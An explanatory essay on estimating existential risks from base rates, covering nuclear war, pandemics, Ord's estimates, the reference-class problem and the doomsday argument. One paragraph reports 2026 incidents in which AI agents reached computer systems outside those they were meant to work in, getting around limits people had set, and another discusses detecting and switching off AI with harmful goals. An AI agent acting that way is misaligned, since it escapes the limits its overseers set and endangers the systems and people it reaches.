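A few bad years are enough to refute the claim that war between large states is obsolete, but they are much weaker evidence about how often such wars will happen. At the postwar rate of one large war every 12.8 years, the chance of at least one in any decade is 54 percent. At the earlier rate of one every 6.2 years, it is 80 percent. The end of the long peace would therefore make a decade with a war like the one in Ukraine only about 1.5 times as likely. Spagat and colleagues call the invasion "just one war" and cautiously predict that the next few decades will be more like 1951–2011 than the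 150 years before, though they accept that the decline may already have reversed.

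## Risks our ancestors did not face

A war in which both sides use nuclear weapons has been possible only since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. No such war has happened in the 77 years since, but that is a shorter record than the 200,000 years over which humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes.

### Splitting the hazard

Let μ be the yearly hazard from dangers that have always existed, and ν the yearly hazard from a danger that began on a known date. Before that date people faced μ alone, and since then they have faced μ + ν. If the new danger began 77 years ago, the chance that humanity would survive both until today is

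e^(−200,000μ) × e^(−77ν)

The 200,000 years appear only in the first factor, with μ. Raising ν from zero to 1 percent a year lowers the second factor from 1 to 0.46 and does not change the first. If archaeologists found that our species was twice as old as they had thought, we would learn more about μ but nothing about ν.

With the likelihood threshold of 0.1 used earlier, the annual risk of natural extinction, μ, has to be below one in 87,000. The same threshold allows the annual risk from nuclear weapons, ν, to be as high as 3 percent, or one in 33. The second limit is about 2,600 times weaker and would match the first only if people survived 200,000 years with nuclear weapons.

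Each new danger needs its own factor. Genetic engineering dates from the 1970s, so nobody has much more than fifty years of experience with it. There is no track record for a technology that does not exist yet.

### Ord's estimates for the next hundred years

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives a figure for each part. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, interviewed him about the estimates, and MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, went through them critically. They are Ord's chances that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

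| Source of the danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other anthropogenic risks, such as a lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Anthropogenic risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
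| AI that does not share human goals | 1 in 10 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord lists natural pandemics separately because modern travel and medicine have changed them so much.

Ord's estimate of natural risk rests on humanity's long record of survival, as he explains in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). His estimate of one in six for total risk has no comparable support. The risk could not have been that high throughout the past, because at one in six per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been less than 1 in 10^150. Ord thinks a much more dangerous period began recently and cannot last long. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of survival would fall to half in under four centuries.

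Ord asks readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective or precise. He starts from a first impression of each risk's size and adjusts it to the evidence. He thinks each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. He also allows for the efforts he expects people to make as the dangers grow, and his figures would be higher if he had assumed nobody would react.

MichaelA finds a factor of three a surprisingly small margin of error for this subject and thinks even the order of magnitude may be in doubt. The possible errors are also lopsided, since a risk that Ord puts at one in ten could be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher.

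The risks with some historical record contribute little to Ord's total. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together add 0.3 percentage points, while AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories add nearly 19. (The rows sum to slightly more than one in six because the figures are rough.) If eighty years of managing nuclear weapons convinced someone that Ord's nuclear estimate was ten times too high, the total would hardly change. To reject his conclusion, someone would have to dispute his estimates for technologies that are still developing and for risks that nobody has thought of yet.

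Ord has no historical record of engineered pandemics to work from, but he thinks one is about 300 times as likely as a natural pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe. Evolution favours germs that kill only if killing helps them spread, whereas a weapons programme or a murderous cult may design a disease in order to kill. Ord attributes relatively little of the risk to research that makes existing germs more dangerous, since those germs are still fairly similar to the wild ones. His argument gives good reason to think the engineered risk is larger than the natural one, but how much larger depends on how many people will want to make such a disease and be able to, which he has to guess.

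Climate change is a new risk, but scientists have learned a good deal about it in only a few years. Ord reports in *The Precipice Revisited* that when he wrote *The Precipice*, the UN's climate panel thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the Earth by between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees. That left about a one in six chance of more than 4.5 degrees, which accounted for much of the existential risk. The panel has since narrowed the range to between 2.5 and 4 degrees and thinks it 95 percent likely that the warming would be below 5. Emissions are also well below the worst path that scientists had considered. Both changes lower the risk, and neither was inferred from how long humanity has survived climate change.

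### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) illustrates the inference from past inventions to future ones by comparing human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been various shades of grey. Bostrom and van der Merwe point out in *How vulnerable is the world?* that nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom defines as a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it" (quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay).

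Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, states can't reliably stop a few people from doing something terrible, and no one can reliably stop states from doing so either.

Bostrom's best example is the nuclear bomb. Building one turned out to require rare materials and a large industry, so only governments could do it. Physicists did not know this until they had worked out the details. If anybody could have made a bomb from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, it is hard to see how cities could have survived. He concludes that humanity was lucky, since it had taken no precautions in case the bomb proved easy to make.

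Suppose people have made a thousand major inventions and none was a black ball. Laplace's rule then puts the chance that the next one is black at one in 1,002. But it also gives an even chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,001 inventions, and people now invent things much faster than they used to.

Even this calculation treats the draws as random, but people reach the easiest inventions first. Nobody in the Bronze Age could have drawn the nuclear ball, so thousands of years without drawing it were no evidence of whether it was in the urn. Earlier draws are mostly evidence about inventions that took little knowledge or power to make.

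The order in which technologies are invented can also help. According to Ord, the fastest vaccine development before COVID-19 took ten years, but several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within one. He is also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and machines that can detect unknown germs in waste water, which work against many diseases and do little to help anyone make one. If people develop enough protective technologies like these first, a later invention that would have destroyed civilization may instead be harmful but survivable.

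### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

The rule of succession puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next year at one in 79, or 1.3 percent, if each year since 1949 counts as one trial. It puts the chance of at least one such war by the end of 2100 at 49 percent. (Compounding 1.3 percent over 74 years would give 61 percent, but under the rule the yearly estimate falls after every further year of peace.)

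These figures depend heavily on the uniform prior behind the rule. Other starting assumptions give very different answers from the same 77 years:

| Starting assumption | Chance of war next year | Chance of war by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1 in 79 | 49% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1 in 156 | 29% |
| As if we had already seen 1,000 years with one war | 1 in 1,077 | 6% |
| Half the probability on "it never happens", the rest uniform | 1 in 6,241 | 0.6% |

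None of these is obviously right. The uniform prior gives far too much weight to very high yearly chances of nuclear war. The last row follows Haldane's approach and suits someone who thinks deterrence may well be infallible. In the third row, the estimate hardly changes, from one in 1,000 to one in 1,077. Each of these figures mostly reflects what was assumed beforehand.

Without a prior, we have only an upper limit of 3 percent on the yearly chance of nuclear war. A yearly chance that high would make a nuclear war by 2100 about 90 percent likely, so the track record is only ten to one evidence against even that very bleak view.

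The yearly chance has probably not stayed constant either. The number of nuclear states has grown from two to nine since 1949, while the number of warheads has fallen greatly since 1986. In his update, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen since he wrote the book. He pointed to the invasion of Ukraine, the collapse of funding for arms control work, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which was due to expire in early 2026 and could not be renewed again. He thought stockpiles would most likely begin to grow.

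A nuclear war would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Ord says that, with the arsenals of the time, there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war to human extinction, nor a solid account of how one could permanently end civilization, so he puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only one in 1,000. If the chance of a nuclear war by 2100 were 49 percent, his figure would imply that about one such war in 500 would be an existential catastrophe. Wiblin and colleagues report that he thinks wars between great powers add more than one percentage point to existential risk, much more than nuclear war adds directly, because they would make other dangers worse.

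### What near misses show

People who think we have been lucky point to near misses. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. According to a US airman who says he was there, a launch officer at one site received an apparently genuine order to fire that same year. In his account, two armed men then ran to another site with orders to shoot a lieutenant if he kept refusing to abort his launch.

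Avoiding nuclear war through a series of near misses is weak evidence that the safeguards are reliable, though some people conclude from it that they have passed every test. Suppose there have been twenty near misses, each with the same chance p of causing a nuclear war. The chance of surviving all twenty is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 14 percent. Twenty escapes therefore exclude, at the 5 percent level, only chances above about 14 percent each, so the record is compatible with safeguards that fail one time in eight.

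The number of near misses has little effect on the yearly limit. Twenty incidents in 77 years, each with a 14 percent chance of starting a war, give a yearly chance of 3.6 percent. If we used only the 77 quiet years, we would exclude yearly chances above 3.8 percent at the 5 percent level, which is almost the same. With forty near misses, the limit on each would fall to 7 percent, and the yearly limit would still be just under 4 percent. A longer list of incidents means that war had more chances to start but that each chance was probably smaller, and these two effects nearly cancel.

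Whether these false alarms suggest that war is likely therefore depends on how each one ended, not simply on how many there were or on the fact that none led to war. If operators dismissed an alarm because a second, independent system showed nothing, the safeguards worked as designed and would probably do so again. If the airman's account is true, the outcome depended on a few people's decisions in a confused emergency, which is much less reassuring because other people in the same position might have decided differently.

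Some incidents were more dangerous than others. If each of the twenty had carried a one in three chance of war, Kennedy's lower estimate, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about one in 3,300, so most must have been much safer. But the record is compatible with one crisis having had a one in three chance of war.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use Kennedy's odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis to compare new risks with natural ones. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural extinction. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it uses only the worst year. Averaged over 77 years, the risk from the crisis is only about one in 231,000 a year, well below that bound. The argument holds only if other years were also dangerous, or if a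 nuclear war was more likely to kill everyone.

Near misses can also make people safer. After the missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev set up a direct link between their governments because slow messages had nearly led to disaster. But people do not always learn from near misses. Wiblin and colleagues describe how foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a badly maintained pipe at a British laboratory in 2007. After repairs, the authorities renewed the laboratory's licence, and two weeks later the virus leaked again.

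### Does Pinker show that the risks are overstated?

Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* that people tend to exaggerate dangers like these. He objects that the probabilities given for them only express somebody's confidence, and he thinks several things inflate that confidence. Vivid disasters come to mind easily, bad news holds our attention better than good news, and people who predict doom seem more serious than people who stay calm.

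His critics reply that biases can also make us underestimate the risk of extinction. We judge how likely something is partly by how easily we can remember examples, and nobody remembers a human extinction. They add that people who study existential risk know the literature on these biases well, which should make them more careful. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues similarly note that a hundred years ago, it might have seemed extremely implausible that nuclear weapons or climate change could threaten humanity.

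Physicists have underestimated even their own work. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and four years later he was in charge of the first reactor. Toby Ord chose this example because it is striking, so it doesn't show that experts usually underestimate new technology.

Pinker is right that the estimates are subjective, and the disagreement between experts supports him. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* shows a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten. But subjectivity is a reason to doubt low estimates as well as high ones, so it doesn't show that the estimates are too high. Only the argument about bias could justify lower figures, and we can't tell from it how much lower they should be.

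Another reason for caution is that the highest estimates in a ranked list of risks tend to be too high. When someone makes rough estimates for many dangers and ranks them, those with the largest upward errors tend to end up at the top. This applies to Ord's list, where the largest figures are also among the least certain. The bias grows with the size of the errors, so correcting for it would require knowing how large they are.

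### AI, the shortest record

Artificial intelligence has the shortest record. People who regard it as a break with the past often argue, as Ord does, that humans control their future because of their intelligence and ability to work together. If they build something more intelligent than themselves, they may lose that control, as other apes have lost control of their own future. Ord gives a 50 percent chance that people will build such a system this century and a 20 percent chance that they will then lose control of their future, for a combined chance of 10 percent. In his later update, he counted it as good news that language models take in plenty of information about human values from the enormous amounts of human writing they learn from, though it remains hard to make them act on it. He also took some comfort that these models were not agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by taking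 actions, but he expected people to build agents out of them, and companies have since done so.

Pinker sees AI as an ordinary technology that engineers develop step by step, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. On this view, AI is comparable to electricity or aircraft, which were dangerous at first and became much safer. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* adds that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide government decisions. The risk could still be high, because an unreliable forecast may be too low. Engineers learned to make aircraft safe by investigating crashes, so the comparison works as long as humanity can survive AI accidents.

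In some incidents in 2026, AI agents reached computer systems outside the ones they were supposed to work in. Like nuclear near misses, these incidents fit both views. People who expect a break with the past can point out that the agents got around limits people had set, even though they were much weaker than later agents may be. Those who see AI as an ordinary technology can treat the incidents as familiar security failures that did limited damage and that companies can now fix. As with false alarms, knowing which safeguards failed and what finally stopped the agents would help more than knowing how many incidents there were, though even a full account would apply only to the systems of 2026.

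### Multiplying the chances that safeguards fail

When there is no useful base rate, one can list the things that could prevent a catastrophe and estimate how likely each is to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, do this for AI. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

1. Scientific obstacles stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
2. Humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
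3. People build extremely powerful AI, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. Some systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect them and switch them off.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The chance of this is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary forecasters:

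| Chance that each barrier fails, given that the earlier ones have | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|
| 10% for all four | 0.01% |
| 50% for all four | 6.25% |
| 90%, 80%, 50% and 60% | 21.6% |
| 95%, 70%, 80% and 90% | 47.88% |
| 90% for all four | 65.61% |

The pessimist in the last row thinks each barrier is nine times as likely to fail as the optimist in the first row does, so the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high. The method therefore can't settle their disagreement, but it does show where they disagree. Someone who is 80 percent sure that one of the first two barriers will hold must also be more than 75 percent sure that one of the last two would hold if both of those failed, to keep the total risk below 5 percent. Cappelen and colleagues think each barrier faces serious problems. For example, countries and companies are racing one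 another, which makes a lasting ban difficult. They conclude that the total risk is probably at least 5 percent.

Their figures are not directly comparable with Ord's. They consider a few thousand years, while he considers one century, and they count a future as destruction if people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. Over thousands of years, even a very small yearly chance of failure can add up to a large one, which is their main reason for doubting the fourth barrier.

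The result also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Adding a fifth barrier with an even chance of holding would lower the 6.25 percent to about 3 percent, and ten such barriers in all would lower it to about 0.1 percent. Assigning each barrier 50 percent is therefore not neutral, because someone has to decide how many barriers there are. Cappelen and colleagues accept that there may be other ways to survive and suggest adding a category for them.

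People also easily forget to estimate each barrier's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, in which each barrier fails 10 percent of the time, or a hard one, in which each fails 90 percent of the time. Taken alone, each barrier has a 50 percent chance of failing. But the chance that all four fail is 33 percent, more than five times the 6.25 percent that comes from multiplying those chances. Once three barriers have failed, the problem is almost certainly hard, so the fourth has about a 90 percent chance of failing. Someone who answers "50 percent" for all four barriers has probably overlooked this.

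For nuclear war, the same method has an advantage over counting years without one, because some safeguards have their own track records. Warning systems have produced many false alarms, so their operators can measure how often these occur and how often a second system catches them. They have no such data on what a leader would do after both systems failed. People can test oversight methods on current AI systems, but the third and fourth barriers matter most for systems powerful enough to destroy humanity, and nobody has tested either barrier on such a system.

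## Choosing which past cases count as comparable

Anyone who wants a base rate for nuclear war, an engineered disease or powerful AI has to decide which past events are comparable. Every event belongs to many classes, and those classes can have very different base rates. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*.

### The Englishman in Madeira

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. A doctor relying on the figures for English people would advise him against moving there, but one relying on the figures for people with tuberculosis would recommend it. Both statistics can be true if few of the English people in Madeira have tuberculosis.

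The obvious solution is to look up English people with tuberculosis. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach recommended a general rule of using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. He saw that this rule does not always give an answer, because a doctor may have good records for English people and for people with tuberculosis, but none for English people with tuberculosis. Each further detail about Smith also leaves fewer people to compare him with. If the doctor takes every detail into account, the class contains only Smith, whose outcome is not yet known.

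The same thing happens quickly with humanity. The class of species that have built nuclear weapons has one member, and its story isn't over.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide our decisions, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. Under one older theory, for example, we divide the future into equally likely possibilities and count them, so the answer depends on how we divide it. Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship on its way to Earth. Someone lists a hundred things the aliens might do, one of which is killing everyone, and puts the risk of that at 1 percent. Adding another hundred peaceful possibilities to the list would halve the estimate.

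Hájek suggests that a probability is always relative to a condition. Smith has one chance of recovery given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and neither is *the* chance. This removes the contradiction, but Hájek concedes that it does not tell Smith whether to go.

### Where the outside view works

In some fields, choosing a class of comparable cases is fairly easy, and using it improves forecasts a great deal. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he learned this in the 1970s, while leading a team that was writing a textbook on decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from eighteen months to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done.

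Fox's own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's, but he realised that about 40 percent of those teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but no school ever used it.

Fox had known about the other teams but had not connected them with his forecast. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called Fox's original method the *inside view*, predicting from the plan and the details of the case. The *outside view* means asking what happened in similar cases. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that the inside view produces overly optimistic forecasts because it ties them to plans and scenarios.

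Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, so the story is not much evidence for the method. Large building projects provide better evidence that planners need it. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that railways cost on average 44.7 percent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent more. The forecasts did not improve over the seventy years of data. He attributes the errors partly to honest optimism and partly to promoters who understate costs to get their projects funded. His remedy is to collect similar past projects, work out how far their costs overran, and place the new project within that range. The British government adopted this method for large transport projects in 2004.

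Planners can still disagree about the class. Suppose a railway tunnel has a budget of £1 billion. The average overrun would take the cost to £1.45 billion if we treat it as a railway, or £1.34 billion if we treat it as a tunnel. The two forecasts differ by about 8 percent, and either would usually be much more accurate than the budget. There are many past projects of both kinds, their final costs are known, and they tend to go over budget for similar reasons. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* adds that people forecasting the cost of public projects can agree on the class before anyone knows whom the answer will suit.

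Flyvbjerg admits that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record, and that choosing a reference class is harder for an unfamiliar technology. Both problems apply to forecasts of human extinction.

### Famines, inventions and species

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated a base rate for global disasters. He took death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each by the world's population at the time. Seventeen events killed at least 1 percent of humanity in less than a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2 percent a year.

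A different starting date would change this figure. Even if all 17 events fell within the past two thousand years, the rate for that whole period would be only about 0.8 percent a year. Steinhardt suspects that older records leave out many disasters, which is a good reason to start later. One could argue for starting much later still, because the world has been calmer since about 1960. The first half of the twentieth century had nine famines and five major wars that each killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity, while the second half had only one of each.

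For disasters that kill 10 percent of humanity, Steinhardt gives a rate of 0.2 percent a year, or about a 5 percent chance in the next 25 years. Among disasters that kill more than 1 percent of humanity, the data roughly fit a rule that those ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. He read the figure off that curve rather than counting past cases.

Extending the curve to a disaster that kills everyone would give a rate of 0.02 percent a year, or one in 5,000. Steinhardt doesn't do this, and humanity's long survival shows that it would be a mistake, because at that rate the chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about four in a billion billion. The curve must therefore bend somewhere between the famines of recent centuries and extinction, but the data cannot show where. The curve also overestimates the rate of smaller disasters. It implies a rate of about 20 percent a year for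 events that kill at least 0.1 percent of humanity, but the recorded rate is 8 percent.

Steinhardt also considers the extinction of other species. At the usual rate of roughly one in a million a year, about 4 percent of mammal species would have died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 34 percent did, and he follows a review that concludes humans were the main cause in much of the world. So the base rate of extinction for a mammal species is about eight times higher in the period when people were spreading around the globe.

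For AI, risk estimates differ even more depending on which past cases count as comparable. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee what a radical new technology will do, and that we should go ahead with AI as we did with fire and printing. Alexander imagines someone defending this with a base rate for major inventions. None of the hundred since the beginning of agriculture killed humanity, so the risk from a new one is about 0 percent. He then offers a rival base rate. About a dozen times, a species in the human family has given rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, so the risk is about 100 percent.

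Under Laplace's rule of succession, these figures become 1 in 102 (about 1 percent) and 13 in 14 (about 93 percent). The estimates still differ by a factor of nearly 95, while those for the railway tunnel differ by 8 percent.

Alexander does not endorse either class, and both have obvious faults. Most of the hundred inventions, such as the plough, could not have killed everyone, so it is not surprising that they didn't. In the class of successor species, *Homo habilis* did not design *Homo erectus*, and some early human species may have gradually turned into the next one. Nearly all species die out, most of them without producing a cleverer successor, so the disappearance of a dozen more does not show that their successors caused it.

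### Reference class tennis

People on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Each side answers the other with a class that supports its own view, and neither has a reason to stop. Someone who thinks today's warnings are exaggerated can group them with earlier warnings that came to nothing, while someone who takes them seriously can group AI with invasive species. Alexander concludes that we would need an argument for preferring one base rate to another, and that finding that argument is as hard as thinking about the question in any other way.

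The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the phrase "outside view" makes things worse and advises people to stop using it. It originally meant finding the frequency of an outcome in a class of similar cases, but he noticed people using it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Some of these methods are sensible, but the experiments that gave the outside view its good reputation did not test them. Kokotajlo wants people to name the method they are using. "This sounds too strange to be true" is much easier to challenge than "on the outside view, this is unlikely".

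One of his readers proposed a stricter rule. If the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, we are drawing an analogy and should not call the result a base rate. The case of Kahneman's team easily satisfies this rule, because it was one more group of academics and teachers writing a textbook. The case of a machine more intelligent than any human does not satisfy it for either class in the exchange about AI.

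Other readers thought Kokotajlo's advice went too far, because most people still pay too little attention to statistics about similar cases. They preferred to say "an outside view", which at least makes clear that there are others. Either habit would help, but people would still have to choose which class of past cases to use.

### Causes, averages and adjustments

An attractive way to choose is to ask which features of the past cases caused the outcome. The number of vowels in John Smith's name has nothing to do with his lungs, so his doctor can ignore it. Steinhardt uses this approach to compare new technologies with past catastrophes. He argues that being a new technology raises the risk very little, because people have developed many technologies without causing a catastrophe on the scale he studies. He looks instead for features the technology shares with the wars, epidemics and invasions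 that did cause such catastrophes. He finds that to affect the whole world, a danger must either start out very large or have a way to grow, by copying itself or by coordinating many people. He therefore worries about engineered germs, which copy themselves, and about AI, which can be copied and might also learn to coordinate.

This is much better than choosing a class by its name, but it still does not produce a probability. Steinhardt found the dangerous features by looking at catastrophes. To get a base rate, he would also have to count the cases where the same features did no great harm, and there must be many of them. As he explains, most predators do not exterminate their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. Most new germs do not exterminate their hosts either, because a germ that kills too many hosts runs out of new ones to infect.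 His list therefore has the opposite fault to Macaulay's, since it contains only cases where the harm occurred, while Macaulay's contained only warnings that failed.

People also disagree about which causes are relevant. Those who see AI as an ordinary technology think its makers' control over it matters most, while those who fear it think its intelligence does. Each side uses its theory of AI to choose its comparison cases, so those cases cannot independently support the theory.

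Another suggestion is to average the forecasts from several classes. This works well for the railway tunnel, where the two forecasts are close together and average £1.39 billion. For AI, the average of 1 percent and 93 percent is 47 percent if the two classes have equal weight, but about 10 percent if inventions have 90 percent of the weight. Because the lower figure is close to zero, the average is roughly equal to the weight we choose to give the higher one.

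The result also depends on the number of classes and the kind of average. If somebody splits inventions into machines, fuels, medicines and means of communication, and each of these four classes has a risk of about 1 percent, averaging them with the 93 percent class gives about 19 percent. With only two classes, at 1 percent and 93 percent, the ordinary average is 47 percent, but the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 10 percent.

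Kahneman advises starting from a base rate and adjusting it. If all we know about a woman is that she lives in New York, we should guess that she is of average height for the city. If we then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school's basketball team, we should guess a little higher. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), an assessment of cost risks, recommends that forecasters depart from the base rate only if they have robust and clear evidence that the project is more or less risky than the others in its class.

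Adjusting works if the starting point is roughly right or the evidence is strong enough to correct it. Suppose two people start from the 1 percent and 93 percent figures for AI, and both then learn something that favours danger by ten to one. The first moves to 9 percent and the second to 99 percent, so they still disagree widely even though both responded correctly to the same evidence. Adjusting also risks counting the same fact twice, as when someone chooses the class of successor species because AI may become more intelligent than people, then raises the estimate again for the same reason.

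Steinhardt starts with a historical base rate, a 5 percent chance that a disaster will kill a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. He then adds 10 percentage points because he expects AI to raise the risk, so two thirds of his forecast comes from his judgment about AI. This is a legitimate way to forecast, but the 15 percent total is not a historical base rate.

### Is our own time typical?

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), Freddie deBoer tries to avoid choosing among disasters or inventions by using all of human history as the comparison class. Copernicus taught us not to assume that the Earth has a special place in the universe, and deBoer thinks we should be just as reluctant to assume that we live at a special time. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years. If they last another 50,000, a person who lives to 100 will see only a tiny part of human history. DeBoer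 asks how likely it is that this part contains the most important period.

DeBoer puts the share at 0.33 percent. Alexander points out in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the correct figure is 0.033 percent, or one in 3,000, so the error made deBoer's case look weaker than it is. DeBoer grants that we could be living at a special time, but he considers this an extraordinary claim and suspects that people find it easy to believe because it flatters them.

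Alexander answers that the calculation treats every century as equally likely to contain the great event. This is reasonable for asteroid strikes, but not for events that depend on people or technology. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether a warning of American missiles was real. This could only have happened after missiles were invented, yet by deBoer's reasoning it would be an astonishing coincidence that it happened within the lifetime of people now in middle age.

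Alexander therefore considers other clocks, which measure history by births or by economic and technical progress. Here is how much of history they put within a single lifetime:

| What the clock measures | Share of history within a lifetime |
|---|---|
| Years | 0.03% |
| Births | 7% |
| Productivity, in proportional growth | 15% |
| World output, in proportional growth | 20% |
| Productivity, in absolute growth | 35% |
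| World output, in absolute growth | 66% |

The figure for births is the share of all humans ever born who are alive today, and the last four figures are Alexander's rough estimates for deBoer's life so far. Alexander prefers 15 percent for the chance that the most important technical advance to date falls within one lifetime. There have been two economic changes as large as the arrival of farming or industry, so he doubles this to get about a 30 percent chance of another in our lifetime.

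Alexander's argument is a good reply to deBoer but a shaky forecast. Doubling the last figure in the table would give 132 percent, which cannot be a probability. He has calculated an expected number of events, and an expected 0.3 events means about a 26 percent chance of at least one. More importantly, the clocks give estimates that differ by a factor of 2,000, and he prefers the ones based on technology because of what he thinks causes such changes. His use of the principle therefore depends on knowledge of causes, which it was supposed not to need.

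Even one in 3,000 would be only a starting point, to be revised in light of more specific evidence. Alexander notes that the chance of being born in Los Angeles is about one in 2,000, but that anyone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. Similarly, a reader of deBoer's essay argued that a passenger whose plane has just lost a wing should not take comfort from the fact that only one flight in ten million crashes. The reader thought nuclear weapons were like the missing wing. One may disagree, but settling the question would require examining the danger from nuclear weapons directly.

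### The doomsday argument

DeBoer uses the idea that our time is typical to dismiss predictions of catastrophe. The same idea also leads to the *doomsday argument*, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed. It goes like this:

1. Imagine a list of all the humans who will ever live, in order of birth.
2. Assume that we are equally likely to be anywhere on the list. There is then a 95 percent chance that we are not in the first 5 percent.
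3. About 117 billion people have been born so far. If they make up more than 5 percent of the list, fewer than 2.34 trillion people will ever live.
4. That leaves at most 2.22 trillion births. At the present rate of about 130 million a year, they will take about 17,000 years.

We can do the same calculation with years. If we are not in the first 5 percent of humanity's time on Earth, the 200,000 years so far leave at most 3.8 million more. The formula used earlier for natural extinction also gives the chance that humanity ends within any given period, measured in either births or years.

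| | Counting years | Counting births |
|---|---|---|
| Human history so far | 200,000 years | 117 billion births |
| Time left, with 95% confidence | At most 3.8 million years | At most 17,000 years |
| Even chance of ending within | 200,000 years | 900 years |
| Chance of ending in the next 100 years | 1 in 2,001 | 1 in 10 |

In the doomsday argument, counting births instead of years makes the estimated risk of an apocalypse over the next century 200 times as high. Alexander wondered whether the argument could give the chance of an apocalypse within a lifetime, and guessed 7 percent. Counting births gives about 8 percent for an 80-year lifetime.

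DeBoer's claim that we are typical conflicts with his assumption, which he calls conservative, that humanity will last another 50,000 years. At the present birth rate, 6.5 trillion more people would be born in that time, and everyone born so far would belong to the first 2 percent of humanity. Either we are typical in deBoer's sense and his assumption is probably wrong, or we may be that unusual and he can't use typicality to rule out living in an important century.

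Defenders of the doomsday argument can point out that it works for most people who use it. However many humans there turn out to be, 95 percent of them will be right if they say they are not in the first 5 percent. The thousandth human would have been badly wrong to conclude that at most 19,000 more people would be born, but the argument is expected to fail for the first 5 percent.

The reference-class problem returns here because we could make the list from a different group. If it includes only people born since 1949, when a two-sided nuclear war became possible, the limit falls from 17,000 years to roughly 1,400. If it includes every species of *Homo*, the limit rises. At least 95 percent of the people on each list will be right about their place on it, but the limits differ, and the argument gives no basis for choosing between them.

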